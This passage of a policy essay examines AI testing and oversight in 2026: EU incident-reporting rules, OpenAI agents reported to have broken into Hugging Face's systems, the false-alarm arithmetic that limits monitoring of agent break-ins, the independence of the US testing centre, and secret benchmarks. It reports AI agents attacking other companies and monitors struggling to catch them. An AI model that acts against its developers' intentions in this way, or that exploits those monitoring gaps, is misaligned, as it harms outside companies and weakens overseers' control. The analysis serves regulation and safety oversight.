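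The public evidence isn't enough to show who is right. A company can have legitimate reasons to protect confidential information and still make its staff afraid to help an evaluator. The three researchers said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement about safety. Written rules on what employees may tell an evaluator would protect both sides, as long as the company can't change them during an audit.

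In August, the EU opened a confidential channel through which people who work with AI providers can report violations to the regulator, as Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. The channel wouldn't help METR get answers during an audit, and it could fail if employees doubt that their identity will stay secret.

### Learning about failures afterwards

When tests and audits miss a problem, regulators have to learn about it from incidents. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. OpenAI identified its own models as the attacker five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI promised a technical report within weeks and published it on 26 August, more than six weeks after the period the report described.

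Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post. Gao reports that Benifei wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. His complaint seems partly unfair to OpenAI, because *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) reports that the company also disclosed the events to the AI Office. *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes a Commission official as saying on 31 July that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. But members of parliament and the public still depended on what the companies chose to publish.

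The obvious remedy is a duty to report incidents quickly. Under the EU Code, companies have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, as the law firm BCLP explains. These deadlines are much shorter than the interval between releases. But a deadline only helps if companies agree on what counts as a serious incident. OpenAI filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* notes that the law doesn't make clear how severe an incident has to be before a company must report it.

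Lawyers also disagree about whether the reporting duty covers tests inside a company. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the break-in is probably not covered because the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. Bastians and Herbosch conclude that this incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. The exemption makes sense for an experiment that affects nobody outside the laboratory, but it is much harder to justify once a model has attacked another company. Basing the duty on harm to outsiders would avoid this problem.

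The Commission has started to test the reach of its powers. In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used" (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). Uuk adds that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

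By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Legal experts had questioned that reading in October. Even if it holds up, the formal process will have begun about five months after the attack. That may be soon enough to punish a company or clarify the law, but it is too late to affect how the models involved are used.

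METR has proposed a process that would not depend on regulators. Companies would log every case in which agents clearly act against their developers' or users' intentions, and outsiders would investigate the causes of the most serious ones. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies. A shared log could reveal a pattern that no single company would notice. It could also fail because a company that looks hard for incidents will appear more dangerous than one that doesn't.

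Companies can catch some failures sooner by monitoring what their models do. Küsters doubts that this offers much protection in practice, because noticing bad behaviour in one transcript is easier than raising useful alarms across millions. The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of break-ins and wrongly flags only 0.1% of ordinary runs. Anthropic found about one break-in per 23,500 runs in its hacking tests. At that rate, a million runs would contain about 43 break-ins. The monitor would catch about 42 and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be real. Checking every alarm for 15 minutes would take one person more than six working weeks.

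Ordinary use contains far more runs and probably far fewer break-ins, which makes the ratio worse. A company can reduce the workload by monitoring risky activities more closely than others or by blocking dangerous actions automatically, though blocking will sometimes stop legitimate work. The example also assumes a good monitor, but the one Anthropic tried on Mythos 5's transcripts flagged about 1% of the model's actions.

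### Staff, money and independence

All these remedies create work for small public bodies. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the EU's powers took effect, as Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Its first requests for information went to more than 30 providers, or about one provider per employee.

Suppose all 36 people worked in teams of three, and each evaluation took 20 working days. With 220 working days in a year, the unit could complete about 130 evaluations annually. If ten developers each released five models a year, testing every model for each of the Code's four compulsory risks would take 200 evaluations. The unit therefore has to choose a few claims to check and accept the developers' word for the rest. Random checks could still encourage honesty, because developers wouldn't know which results the AI Office would try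 to reproduce.

The American centre for testing AI has even less money. The government recently renamed it from CAISI to CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Timing people on one new set of 50 long tasks would cost about a tenth of the American allocation. The centre's director lost the job within days of starting in April, a successor resigned after a few months, and the centre has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August.

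More money would help, and OpenAI is among those who have asked for it, but money doesn't determine who controls the results. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

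Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters of the change think closeness to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more funding. Both effects are possible at once, because a tester with the president's attention can get a warning acted on quickly, but the public has less reason to believe the tester when it reports no problems with a model. The Associated Press compares AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crashes cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. Regular publication would be a useful safeguard for AI too, because outsiders would notice if results suddenly stopped or changed in tone.

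### Secret tests

The White House has not published its framework for testing frontier models, though the framework itself is not classified. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) points out that companies outside the process, researchers and even American allies have to guess how it works. They can't check whether the benchmark is saturated, how hard the testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, or whether the government treats rival companies equally.

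One good reason to keep the questions secret is that developers can train a model for a test they have seen. Hacking tests may also contain working attacks that would be dangerous to publish. There is a commercial reason too, as the executive order requires protection for the intellectual property of companies that submit unreleased models, and few would submit one if competitors could learn how it worked.

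Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, distinguish between publishing a test's questions and publishing its procedures. They describe how well a question separates the strongest models as

*d* = φ(*θ* − *c*) × (1 − *z*)

where *θ* is the question's difficulty, *c* is the ability of the best models, and *z* is the question's exposure, from 0 for a secret question to 1 for one that developers have fully prepared for. The function φ is largest when difficulty and ability match. If publication raises *z* from 0.1 to 0.8, the last factor falls from 0.9 to 0.2, and the question loses almost 80% of its value. Publishing the procedures doesn't have this effect, and it lets outsiders judge whether the test is sound.

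They therefore recommend secret questions, open procedures, independent governance and public funding. For the American test, open procedures could mean publishing who writes and checks the questions, how much computing time a model gets, how many models the government has tested and how large the errors are. Whether to publish the exact threshold is harder to decide, because developers need to know it to plan but might try to make their models score just below it.

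The argument for public funding is that whoever builds a good test gets only part of its benefit. Suppose a new set of questions costs $1 million to build and is worth $3 million to regulators, buyers and developers together. A private company that can collect only 20% of that value, or $600,000, won't build it. This simple economic model doesn't show how large the shortfall is, but it fits a field where the hardest tests are expensive and everyone benefits from the scores.

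Secrecy does not stop a benchmark from becoming too easy. In the formula, a question becomes useless once *c* is far above *θ*, even when *z* is zero. If a classified benchmark becomes too easy, fewer people are in a position to notice. Theresa Payton, a chief information officer in the Bush administration, told the Daily Signal that "trust and transparency go together" and that the government could have both transparency and national security.

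### Whether an imperfect test is better than none

If regulators waited for reliable tests, they would have to either stop all releases or allow them without evidence. Many people therefore prefer flawed tests to none. Singer and colleagues similarly call California's SB 53 a critical first step. Past results give some support for using flawed tests. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, but testing on them still provided early evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long attacks.

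The opposing worry is that a poor test leads people to drop precautions. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, which would cause €50 million of harm unless the developer adds safeguards costing €1 million. The expected harm is €10 million, so the safeguards are worth requiring. The model then doesn't show the ability on a test, which supposedly reduces the chance to 1%. The expected harm now seems to be only €500,000, so the regulator drops the requirement. But if poor elicitation means the chance is really 16%, the expected harm is €8 million.

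A regulator that knew the test was weak would have used the 16% figure and kept the safeguards. The test would then have been slightly informative and done no damage beyond its cost. Whether an imperfect test is better than none therefore depends on whether its users know how often a dangerous model would fail it. Testers can estimate this by giving the test to models known to have the ability, and they need to repeat the estimate as models and tools change.
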